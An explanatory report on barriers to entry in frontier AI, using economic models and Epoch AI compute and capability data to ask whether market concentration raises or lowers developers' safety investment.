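# Barriers to entry in frontier AI and their effect on safety investment

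## How entry into frontier AI and spending on safety are connected

Barriers to entry are the costs and restrictions that keep new firms out of a market even when the firms already in it earn high profits. In frontier AI, the business of building the most capable general-purpose AI models, a newcomer needs chips, money and researchers that a few companies already have. Economists usually study whether customers in such a market pay too much. Because AI products may harm people who never bought them, it also matters whether companies with few rivals put more or less effort into making their systems safe.

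### What a frontier developer does

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. Staff first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes this data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips to produce a base model with broad but unrefined abilities. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model for its intended uses, for instance by rewarding the answers that people prefer. This stage needs less computing but a great deal of human labour. The developer then builds the model into a product such as ChatGPT, releases it, and continues to monitor and update it.

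The largest costs are researchers and compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A new developer must raise this money before it has a model to sell.

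Researchers are also scarce because, as Vipra and Korinek (2023) point out in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, the necessary expertise takes years to acquire. A newcomer therefore has to fill some posts by hiring people who already work for the leaders. Much training data is public, but large technology companies also hold emails, searches and documents that outsiders cannot get. Customers' conversations with a chatbot can become training data too, and their payments help finance the next model. OpenAI turned from research to commercial products to pay for its computing.

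### Barriers, concentration and contestable markets

*Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) compares two rival definitions of a barrier to entry that economists use. Under Joe Bain's definition, barriers are high to the extent that established firms can keep prices above the lowest average cost in the long run without attracting new firms. George Stigler's narrower definition includes only costs that a newcomer must bear and an established firm does not. If an established firm once spent a billion dollars on its first competitive model, and a newcomer would have to spend the same amount today, that expense would not be a barrier under Stigler's definition but might be a high one under Bain's.

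Schmalensee uses a small model to show why Bain's definition is the better guide to whether entry will happen. Demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, production is free once a firm has paid its entry cost, and each firm chooses how much to sell. In the model's units, a monopolist earns 0.25 before entry costs, and two competing firms earn 1/9 (about 0.11) each. An entrant that would have to pay 0.15 therefore stays out, and the monopolist goes on earning 0.25. The incumbent's own entry cost makes no difference because it is sunk, meaning the firm cannot recover it by leaving.

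Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or inputs. A concentrated market can still be competitive. If a single coach company runs between two towns, but any operator in the region could start a service tomorrow and withdraw it next week at no loss, the company could not charge much above its costs. A rival would enter, undercut it and leave with the profits. Passengers would therefore pay roughly what they would pay if ten companies served the route.

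In a contestable market, the threat of entry disciplines incumbents, however few they are. The term comes from Baumol's *Contestable Markets* (1982). According to a summary of the theory at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, a market is perfectly contestable if entry and exit are free, no costs are sunk, and newcomers have the same technology as incumbents. No real market meets all these conditions, so economists describe markets as more or less contestable.

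Frontier AI looks like one of the less contestable markets. A failed entrant can resell its chips, but it cannot recover the money it spent training an uncompetitive model. A leaked memo by a Google engineer disputed this view as early as May 2023, claiming that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection from open-source rivals. Vipra and Korinek rejected the claim for the most capable models, where high fixed costs favour a few large producers, but they expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

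### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is the money, staff and compute a developer spends, and the delay it accepts, to make its systems less likely to cause harm. The money pays for outside audits, rewards for people who report vulnerabilities, and data for training models to refuse dangerous requests. The staff include red teams, who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, and researchers who could otherwise be improving the product. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats compute as a fixed budget that a lab divides among serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. Its baseline assumes that 50 percent goes to capabilities and 5 percent to safety, but developers publish too little to check these shares.

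Delay means holding back a release or slowing development. It is the hardest form of safety investment to see from outside, because a company with a large safety team can still release its models too early, and its accounts would not show it. Six AI and chip companies committed to safety controls and audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but Gan notes that the accord sets no limit on speed.

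Waiting also carries risk, however. In Gan's model, one danger builds up each month that an AI system of a given capability is in use, and another comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Slower development gives safety researchers more time before each step but prolongs exposure to the danger at the current level. If safety research produced no knowledge and all the danger came from use, delay would make matters worse. Delay counts as an investment because of what people learn in the meantime.

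### Why even a monopolist spends too little

A developer pays the whole cost of its safety work but suffers only part of the harm when a system goes wrong. The harm that falls on others is called the safety externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of fake intimate images, which distress the person shown but may do no harm to the company whose system produced them. If a developer would pay for 4 percent of the harm its product might do, a dollar of safety work that prevents ten dollars of expected harm saves the company forty cents. A company that seeks only profit will not spend that dollar.

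This argument does not depend on competition. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) makes the point formally by starting with a monopolist that must decide whether to release a technology that may prove unsafe. In the simplest version, with invented numbers, a safe product earns the firm 1 and gives its customers a further benefit of 1, while an unsafe one does harm of 100, of which the firm pays 4. The firm gains on average from a release if the probability of the unsafe case is below 20 percent, but society as a whole gains only if it is below about 2 percent. Between those figures, the monopolist releases a product that it ought to hold back.

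Choi and colleagues' model also accounts for the benefits that the firm does not collect, which make it more hesitant to release than it should be. The firm releases too readily only if the ratio of total harm to its liability is greater than the ratio of total benefit to its profit. With the numbers above, a liability of 50 would make the firm's decision match society's exactly. The benefits the firm does not collect and the harm it does not pay for might roughly cancel for everyday faults, but it is hard to see how they would for a catastrophe that no company could afford to pay for.

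The size of the externality therefore depends in large part on the law. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares AI developers with drug makers, who compete hard to be first but rarely race to the bottom on safety, because they must win regulatory approval and face heavy liability if they cut corners. Liability for AI is much less settled. Tracing a given harm to a particular design choice is difficult, and responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, or the user.

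Whether concentration can make labs account for the harm they risk causing others also depends a good deal on who those others are. Gan's calculation of the "hazard externality" counts only the AI companies' own losses. A catastrophe at one lab destroys what all of them stand to gain, so each of three equal labs takes into account about a third of the danger it adds. Merging the three labs would remove this externality, but not the one in Choi and colleagues' model, where the victims are the public.

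### From barriers to safety in two steps

The claim that barriers to entry make AI safer, or less safe, depends on two causal links. Barriers affect how many incumbents there are and how secure they feel, and these in turn affect what each incumbent invests in safety. Each link needs its own evidence. For example, proof that start-ups cannot buy enough chips to reach the frontier would not show what the surviving companies do with their safety budgets.

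The number of incumbents can vary independently of how secure they are from new entrants. Three companies may race one another at full speed even if barriers to entry are so high that no newcomer could catch them. A lone leader may hurry just as much if it expects a well-funded challenger next year.

Safety rules may also limit entry. Vipra and Korinek observe that the cost of complying with regulation is largely fixed, so large companies bear it more easily and the rules may keep small ones out. They add that a few companies earning monopoly profits can afford more powerful models sooner, and that more powerful models can do harm in more ways. Such a company might therefore double its safety budget and still leave the public at greater risk than before.

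### Two opposed hypotheses

One hypothesis is that having fewer rivals reduces the pressure to cut corners. A developer considering three more months of testing weighs the harm it might avoid against the customers it might lose. If a close rival is about to release a similar model, the developer expects to lose more customers and tests for less time. The rival reasons the same way. In the resulting race to the bottom, each firm cuts safety because the others do, though all would prefer that none did. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the argument even to companies that would like to take more care, since they too have to survive commercially. On this view, a firm with no close rival can delay its release to do more testing. Vipra and Korinek mention that a small number of developers is also easier to monitor.

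The opposite hypothesis is that protected incumbents lose the incentive to take care, because customers with no alternative cannot punish a bad product by leaving. Vipra and Korinek count this among the ordinary harms of monopoly and expect it to reduce investment in quality, including features such as privacy safeguards. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models several firms that pay one provider for access to its language model and compete with each other for customers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise industry profits. The provider may invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full value of its safety work.

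Tsoy's model covers only lower-impact errors of this kind, not catastrophes, which probably explains much of the disagreement. A traveller notices bad advice and can book elsewhere next time. But switching companies wouldn't protect anyone from a disaster that would harm every company's customers alike. Even for lesser risks, customers struggle to judge how safe an AI system is, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes. So the case for competition is strongest when the buyer experiences the fault, and the case against it is strongest when the harm falls on outsiders. Both hypotheses could be true of the same company, for different parts of its safety work.

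Competition does not always make firms release products sooner. Choi and colleagues find that in some conditions firms wait too long, because each would rather let a rival release first and learn from the result whether a similar technology is safe. They call this "insufficient entry", using "entry" to mean releasing a product rather than a new company joining the market.

### How two fields came to share the question

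Competition economists did not originally consider safety. Schmalensee explains that American antitrust policy aims at consumers' surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its buyers and what they pay for it. By that standard, a barrier to entry is as serious as the high prices it protects, and harm to people outside the market does not count. Economists had long studied races, however, and Gan traces the present models to work on patents from 1979 onwards, in which firms spend money to be first to an invention. In 2016 Armstrong and colleagues showed how the value of being first can weaken the incentive to develop AI safely, and economists have since added market structure, liability and learning to models of the race.

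Vipra and Korinek (2023) saw safety risks in both fierce competition and market concentration. They recommended that governments keep the market contestable and hold its leading firms to high safety standards, much as governments regulate public utilities.

The competition agencies of Portugal, France, Britain and Japan have all published reports on the market for foundation models, the large models that other companies adapt to their own uses. According to Choi and colleagues, none of these agencies has systematically examined how competition and AI safety affect each other. They suggest that the agencies may regard safety as outside their remit, or that governments may give priority to lowering entry barriers because they want to keep up in the international AI race. If the second explanation is right, governments are already encouraging new entrants without having examined how they will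 affect safety.

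## Why high fixed costs and feedback loops limit the number of firms

A developer trains a model once and can then sell it to a thousand customers or a hundred million. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the costs into three parts. Pre-training is a large fixed cost. Adapting the model to a particular field, such as health care, adds a much smaller fixed cost, partly because the customer usually already has the necessary data. Each additional answer then costs little to produce.

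A business has economies of scale if its average cost falls as it sells more. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and serving each customer costs $20 a year. In the first year, a developer with one million customers would have an average cost of $1,020 per customer, and a developer with 100 million would have an average cost of $30. An entrant with an equally good model but few customers would lose money at any price near the incumbent's.

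Frontier AI developers also benefit from economies of scope, meaning that one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. The same model can edit an essay, plan a holiday and find errors in computer code. A start-up that sold only to travel agents would have to recover the whole cost of pre-training from them, while a general developer spreads that cost over many industries.

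If these economies are strong enough, they create a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply at lower cost than two. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek saw a tendency towards natural monopoly in frontier AI. They noted that a single producer would avoid the waste of training several large models for the same tasks, but would also gain power over prices. By late 2024, they described fierce competition among several labs and treated concentration as a future risk.

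### How many firms a market can support

Schmalensee's model of entry can also show how many firms a market will hold if anyone is free to enter. Suppose that there are now n equal firms and that production is no longer free. Let a be the price at which nobody buys, b the fall in price for each extra unit sold, and c the cost of producing a unit. Each firm then sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units and makes (a − c)/(n + 1) on each of them. Multiplying the two gives its profit before fixed costs:

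profit per firm = A/(n + 1)², where A = (a − c)²/b

A measures the size of the market, since doubling the number of identical customers would double A. In Schmalensee's example, A equals 1. The figures below are invented and cover the working life of one generation of models.

| Number of firms | Profit per firm if A = $100bn | Profit per firm if A = $400bn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25bn | $100bn |
| 2 | $11.1bn | $44.4bn |
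| 3 | $6.3bn | $25bn |
| 4 | $4bn | $16bn |
| 5 | $2.8bn | $11.1bn |

Firms enter until one more could not recover the fixed cost, F. If market size, A, is $100 billion and F is $4 billion, the market supports four firms, which just break even. A fifth would lose $1.2 billion. If F rises to $16 billion, the market supports only one firm. That firm earns $9 billion after its fixed cost, but no rival enters because two firms would each earn $11.1 billion before the fixed cost and lose $4.9 billion after it. If A then grows to $400 billion, the market supports four firms again.

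The number of firms therefore depends on the ratio of market size (A) to fixed cost (F). It equals √(A/F) − 1, rounded down, so it grows more slowly than the market. With F at $4 billion, a fourfold increase in A raises the number from four to nine rather than sixteen, because each new firm also pushes the price down. High prices do not prove high profits in such a market. The textbook chapter *Cournot Industry Performance* points out that firms can charge more than their marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) and still earn almost nothing after paying to enter.

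Both the fixed cost of developing a frontier model and the size of the market are rising. Korinek and Vipra argue that higher costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, but they also expect the market to grow and think it unclear which will grow faster. The number of developers could also depend on investors' expectations, since a developer can run at a loss for years if its backers expect the market to be enormous later.

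### When spending rises with the market

The example treats F as a given, like the price of a factory, but in some industries firms choose it. The economist John Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost, because competition within the market determines its size. Advertising and research are the usual examples. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton, 2007; first published in 1991) tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries.

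When prices are similar, buyers prefer the better product. An improvement costs the same to develop whether ten thousand people use it or ten million, so it is worth more in a larger market. Incumbents therefore spend more on quality as the market grows, and a newcomer has to match them. The added revenue that might have supported another firm goes into larger research budgets instead. In the example, if every firm has to spend 4 percent of A to keep its customers, the market supports four firms whether A is $100 billion or $100 trillion.

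Sutton's theory predicts a minimum level of concentration, not an exact number of firms. His later survey of the evidence, *Market Structure* (2007), calls this the "bounds approach". As the market grows, the minimum falls towards zero if the set-up cost is fixed, but stays above zero if firms compete by raising their spending. Such competition can produce both high research spending and high concentration. For this reason, *The Biotechnology Sector*, a paper that applies the theory to genetically modified crops, advises care in drawing conclusions from a correlation between the two.

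Not every industry with large sunk costs behaves like this. Lieberman's study of chemical producers, described in UCLA Anderson Review, found that the number of firms rose with demand even though their plants were a sunk cost. This is probably because a buyer of a standard chemical gains nothing if the seller doubles its research budget. In his work on technology industries, Sutton used a number called alpha for how much a firm can benefit from research spending, according to Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations*.

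At the AI frontier, a firm that outspends its rivals on development has probably been able to win a large share of the market. Korinek and Vipra note that scaling laws, the regular relationships between computing power and model performance, make the return on a larger training run more predictable. One better model can also attract customers in many industries at once. But if most customers come to find a cheap model good enough, further spending will win few of them, and growth in demand should bring in new firms.

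### How a market tips to one firm

A market tips when one firm's lead helps it extend that lead, until it has most of the customers. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, such as search engines and social networks. In each of these markets, a pioneer attracted many imitators, and all of them lost money for years in the hope of being the one that survived. When the losses became too great, most gave up, and the one or few that remained could charge monopoly prices.

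Social networking came to be dominated by a few firms largely because people wanted to be where their friends were. A ChatGPT user gains little when a friend joins, so this effect is weaker in AI. Three other feedback loops could concentrate the AI market instead: user data, the use of AI in AI research, and the cost of switching supplier.

### User data

A developer with many users collects many conversations, including signs of which answers people liked. It uses them to train the next model, which gives better answers and attracts more users. A rival with fewer users has less data to learn from, so its model improves more slowly and it loses even more users.

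The feedback loop weakens if each addition of data is worth less than the last. Another million conversations are much more useful to a developer that has one million than to one that has a billion. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can even have the advantage if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. They add that user data is not the main source of improvement in these models. Developers can also use AI to generate synthetic training data, which eases a shortage of data but requires more compute.

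Business data might be more valuable, but companies have been reluctant to let AI developers train on it. *Up the Stack* (Narayanan and Kapur, 2026) warns that this could change quickly, since a developer needs only one willing customer in each industry to get started.

Governments could break the feedback loop by creating public datasets or making large firms share data. But sharing data conflicts with privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Korinek and Vipra therefore suggest regulators could also stop a company from using data from one service, such as email, to train models for another.

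### AI that speeds up AI research

A lab's researchers use its best model to write code for the next one. If that model is better than any rival's, the researchers finish sooner and then have an even better tool for building the generation after that. Korinek and Vipra call this the intelligence feedback loop.

The gap in capability between two AI firms can grow even if the delay between them stays constant. Suppose a follower is always six months behind the leader. If some measure of capability doubles every year, the leader's model is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every three months, the leader's model becomes four times as capable. In the extreme case, a model that could improve itself without human help might leave every rival too far behind to compete.

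The feedback loop stops if each advance is so much harder than the last that better tools cannot compensate. It also weakens if rivals quickly learn the leader's methods or can buy access to its best model. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could require labs to publish research results and give outsiders prompt access to their most capable tools. Their safety warning about this proposal is justified, because the same access could help people who want to misuse a model.

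A leading lab may not want to sell access to its best model. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (2026) argues that a lab with a long lead can charge a high price for access, but a lab with a narrow lead might do better to keep its model private and build products that rivals cannot match. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea. Keeping the model private would stop rivals from using it in their own work.

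Narayanan and Kapur consider a sudden, decisive lead through self-improvement highly implausible, but they leave the argument to a longer paper. That several labs have kept pace so far is weak evidence about what would happen if AI did much more of the research.

### Switching costs

The longer customers use one supplier, the more it costs them to switch. A law firm might upload its documents, write instructions for the model and train its staff to use it. If switching to a rival cost $200,000 and saved the firm $50,000 a year, it would take four years to pay for itself. The firm would stay and add more documents, which would make switching more expensive the following year.

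Common technical standards would make it easier to switch a program from one model to another. Korinek and Vipra also favour services that offer several models for one flat fee, because people who already pay for one subscription hesitate to pay for a second. These measures would help less where the model is one part of a larger system. Pennarun argues in *AI is getting cheaper. It's also risking becoming a walled garden* that customers who also rely on a provider's storage, database and networking may have to rebuild half their infrastructure to change models. He runs a networking company and has a commercial interest, but the problem is familiar from cloud computing.

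### The case that models are interchangeable

Narayanan and Kapur think switching costs barely exist for models themselves. Software can already route a customer's requests to whichever model is cheapest. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell models that perform similarly, and buyers can see this in hundreds of public benchmarks. The three companies also have similar training costs, and none has a local monopoly like those that protected many railways. Cheaper models behind the frontier would make it hard for the leaders to collude to keep prices high.

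Under these conditions, economic theory predicts a price war. If two firms sell identical products, either can take all the customers by charging slightly less. They undercut each other until the price equals marginal cost, which is roughly the cost of computing one more answer. That price leaves nothing to pay for training. This result is called the Bertrand paradox because two firms are enough to eliminate the profits that a single firm would have made.

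Narayanan and Kapur find a similar pattern in the history of expensive infrastructure. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies expanded capacity 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices collapsed, and about $2 trillion of stock-market value disappeared. The lesson for AI is disputable because their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar attributes the thin profits of railways, electricity and telecommunications mainly to regulation.

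Business customers may avoid depending on one supplier. A chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) shows the share of enterprises that use three or more families of AI models rising from 68 to 81 percent. That fits the commodity argument, though a company might equally use several models because each is better at a different job.

A market with interchangeable models may still have few producers. The firms in the free-entry example limited their sales, which left them some margin to put towards the fixed cost. A full price war would leave them no margin. A second firm that foresaw this would not enter, so the market would support only one firm, however large A became. Labs that have already paid for their models may continue a price war for years, but someone still has to finance the next generation. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes a possible future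 called "Brent Crude AI", in which models are as interchangeable as barrels of oil and only a few very rich companies can afford to produce them.

### Lock-in through products

Narayanan and Kapur do not expect the leading labs to accept such low profits. They estimate that the industry will have invested $4–8 trillion in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that over five years at a net margin of 5 percent, it would need annual revenue of $16–32 trillion, and the higher figure is about a quarter of today's world economy. They think the labs will avoid low profits by selling products that customers cannot easily replace with a competitor's, even if the underlying models remain similar.

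Some of these products remember a customer's past work or connect its documents and business processes. Others come with long contracts or as part of office software the customer already buys. Users also get used to a particular model, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users who were attached to its manner protested. The most ambitious products are "digital workers", AI agents that join a company's teams and gradually learn how the company operates. A company that replaced such an agent would lose what the agent had learned, unless the supplier had made that knowledge portable.

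The labs are far from certain to succeed. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT failed to create a strong marketplace, and before signing a contract, large customers can insist on the right to move their data. The labs also have to compete with established software companies such as Microsoft, which already have the customers.

Lock-in could raise or lower the number of firms. It could weaken price competition enough for several incumbents to pay for their next models, but a newcomer would then have to persuade customers to abandon years of accumulated work as well as offer them a better model. The likely result is a handful of incumbents that are better protected from new competitors than one would expect, given how similar their models are. They could better afford safety work than firms selling at cost, but customers would find it harder to leave a firm that neglected it.

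Narayanan and Kapur recommend introducing rules on interoperability and on moving data between suppliers before customers become dependent. They think the American and British competition authorities have so far concentrated on the lower layers of the industry and need to look at the products as well.

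## What the market data show about entry, compute and capital

If AI developers compete by outspending one another, Sutton's theory predicts that development costs will rise with the size of the market and that only a few firms will stay in the lead. Data on computing power, investment and model performance from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test of both predictions.

### How much compute a frontier developer uses

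*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had compute equivalent to about 1.74 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, 615,000. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI.

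These totals are growing so fast that newcomers struggle to catch up. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 17 times as many two years later. A start-up that took those two years to reach OpenAI's 2023 level would have had 6 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of them. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

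A newcomer has to pay for more than a single training run. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments, not for the final runs that produced its models. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. He gives no breakdown, but that total is plausible if most of the experiments never lead to a product.

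OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so a company can reach the frontier without owning a data centre if it can find someone to rent from. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The largest sites show the same division between owners and users. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site at New Carlisle first, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. It has about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is second, at 946 megawatts, and a site in Abilene that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses is third, at 824. Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the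 order could easily be different. The trend is clearer, with the computing power of the largest site doubling every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

### Who can pay for it

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $224 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion. Some of this money pays for ordinary cloud services, so the totals overstate spending on AI. Still, planned spending for 2026 is more than three times the 2024 total, and the increase has accompanied growing demand for AI, as Sutton's theory predicts.

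Even these companies have begun to run short of cash. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion in free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investments, in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they had minus $45.2 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. They can borrow to cover the gap. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

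Smaller companies may not be able to borrow for compute. In Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*, Musk claims that lenders have almost stopped financing companies that have no substantial revenue apart from AI data centres. SpaceX had just borrowed $40 billion for chips, which he attributed to its income from satellites and rocket launches. Musk is not a neutral source, because SpaceX competes with those companies in renting out compute.

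An established company that borrowed $10 billion for chips at 5 percent interest would repay it in five equal annual instalments of $2.31 billion. A newcomer charged 12 percent would pay $2.77 billion a year for the same chips. The difference would be a barrier to entry even under Stigler's narrow definition.

### Why shortages favour large buyers

A data centre takes years to pay for itself, so a supplier that cannot serve everyone favours customers who will sign for years and are sure to stay solvent throughout. Lenders want the same, and may not finance the building until such a customer has signed. A start-up with money for only eighteen months cannot offer this, even if it would pay more per hour. It has to take the capacity that is left over, often at short notice and in smaller blocks than a large training run needs.

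Microsoft signed a contract worth nearly $20 billion with Nebius, a smaller cloud company, to secure computing capacity into the 2030s. However, 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！*, a Taiwanese news report, attributes Microsoft's low spending in the third quarter of 2026 partly to late deliveries from such suppliers. Microsoft also expected to pay more for memory and storage. A buyer of its size can move work between sites when a delivery is late, but a start-up with one site might miss its release date.

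Chip sales are concentrated too. Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. Electricity is also a constraint, because a large site needs as much as a city. Quartz reports that OpenAI's Stargate programme has about seven gigawatts of planned capacity, nearly nine times San Diego's average demand.

Bruegel's *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024) considers how a regulator might share out scarce chips and finds no good answer. If suppliers served customers in order of arrival, the first customer could buy all the chips and resell them. An auction would favour the richest bidder, as the present market does. Quotas would require an official to decide how many chips each company deserves.

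Some AI compute is available on the market. Epoch AI says the five developers in its estimates together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, though their share is rising. SpaceX has rented some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own models. A newcomer would probably find it harder to get the credit to contract for enough compute than to find compute to rent.

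### Many changes of leader among three companies

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from more than 50 tests of language models into one score. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for even 100 days, and the median lead has been about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI.

In Epoch AI's data up to 1 September 2026, the top of the market looks highly competitive, but only three companies had held the lead. Of the 18 models that had held the highest score, counting GPT-4, 13 came from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google. The lead passed from one company to another nine times, and the other eight times a new OpenAI model overtook an earlier one.

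Some of these changes in the lead are too small to be reliable. In June 2026, Epoch scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0. When it recalculated the index with more data, Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7. Epoch acknowledges that several leads would last somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Such corrections could reduce the number of changes but would not add a fourth company to the list.

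Frontier AI therefore seems to combine high barriers to entry with close rivalry among the firms already in the market. A developer that held back its best model for two more months of testing might be overtaken by a rival before release. It might not lose its customers, since price or habit may matter more to them than a few points on an index. But the pressure not to delay comes mainly from other incumbents, so higher barriers to entry would not remove it.

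### How far behind the other developers are

Several companies have come close to the frontier without setting a record. The table lists the best model from each of seven other developers, based on Epoch AI's scores to August 2026. The last column shows how many months before each model's release another model first matched or exceeded its score.

| Developer | Model | Released | Score | Months behind |
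|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | 155.2 | 6 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | July 2026 | 150.2 | 9 |
| Mistral | Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | 142.5 | 16 |

Moonshot, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral were all founded in 2023, and Thinking Machines in 2025. New companies can evidently still build models that would have led the world less than a year earlier, but they find it harder to stay close to the leader. In July 2024, Mistral's best model was 2.5 points behind the leader. By April 2026 the gap was 19 points, although the Mistral model compared, Medium 3.5, is not the company's largest type, judging by its name. DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, five weeks after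 OpenAI's o1 first exceeded its score, but DeepSeek's main model of April 2026 was more than eight months behind.

xAI's record is the most informative because the company had a great deal of money and, unusually, owned most of its compute. Its Grok 4 came within a point of the leader in July 2025, but thirteen months later Grok 4.6 was six points behind. Reaching the frontier may require large amounts of capital, but xAI's experience suggests that capital is not enough to stay there. It also shows that a company has to pay the cost of entry again with each generation of models or fall behind.

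Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail by a similar margin. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was over eight months behind, and GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was seven months behind. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model once they have released it, and Bruegel points out that anyone can modify it for harmful purposes. A leading company that kept a dangerous capability off the market might therefore give the public only months to prepare.

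### What cheaper training changes

An entrant can save money by waiting. The next table compares training estimates from Epoch AI, which labels those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 "speculative" and those for the DeepSeek models "likely". The last column assumes that 10,000 H100 chips each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second without interruption.

| Model | Released | Score | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Time on 10,000 H100s |
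|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147 | 500 | 4 years |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 66 | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146 | 4.2 | 12 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149 | 9.7 | 4 weeks |

DeepSeek came within a point of GPT-5's score eight months later with about a seventh of the compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the V4-Pro run would have cost about $13 million and the Grok 4 run nearly $700 million. These estimates leave out salaries, data, experiments and failed runs, so founding DeepSeek would have taken more than $13 million. But even if they are off by a factor of several, they show that catching up can be much cheaper than going first.

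Better training methods help incumbents as well as followers. An incumbent that learns to train a given model with a seventh of the compute can use the rest to train a stronger one. More efficient training therefore lowers the barrier to entry some months behind the frontier, but may leave the barrier at the frontier as high as before.

Followers may also depend on the leaders' cooperation, because one way to save compute is to train a new model on a stronger model's answers. According to Konwinski, Anthropic adopted a policy that could secretly worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be doing this, then reversed it after researchers criticized it.

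The price of a given level of ability falls for similar reasons. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini set a record score of 136.6. Eleven months later, the company released gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model that scored 136.8. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-20b took less than twice as much compute as training GPT-3 did in 2020. Anyone with suitable hardware could now run a model that scored as well as the previous year's record-holder, and pay only for the computing.

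Falling prices are good for users but make it harder for an entrant to make money. A company eight months behind the frontier has to sell something that others may already be giving away, so it may not earn back what it spent, even if it spent little. Falling prices are therefore evidence of competition behind the frontier, but they don't prove that a business there can survive.

### What public compute could change

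Some people want governments to supply the missing compute. In 2024, the French competition authority suggested public investment in European supercomputers. Bruegel replied that governments could not keep up with the exponential growth in training costs, and that politics might influence who received the computing time.

That objection is convincing at the frontier, because a public cluster of 10,000 H100s would have less than 1 percent of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. But the same cluster could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's in about a month. Public compute on this scale could support entry behind the frontier, provided the programme also paid for experiments and staff, and gave large blocks of computing time to a few teams instead of small amounts to many.

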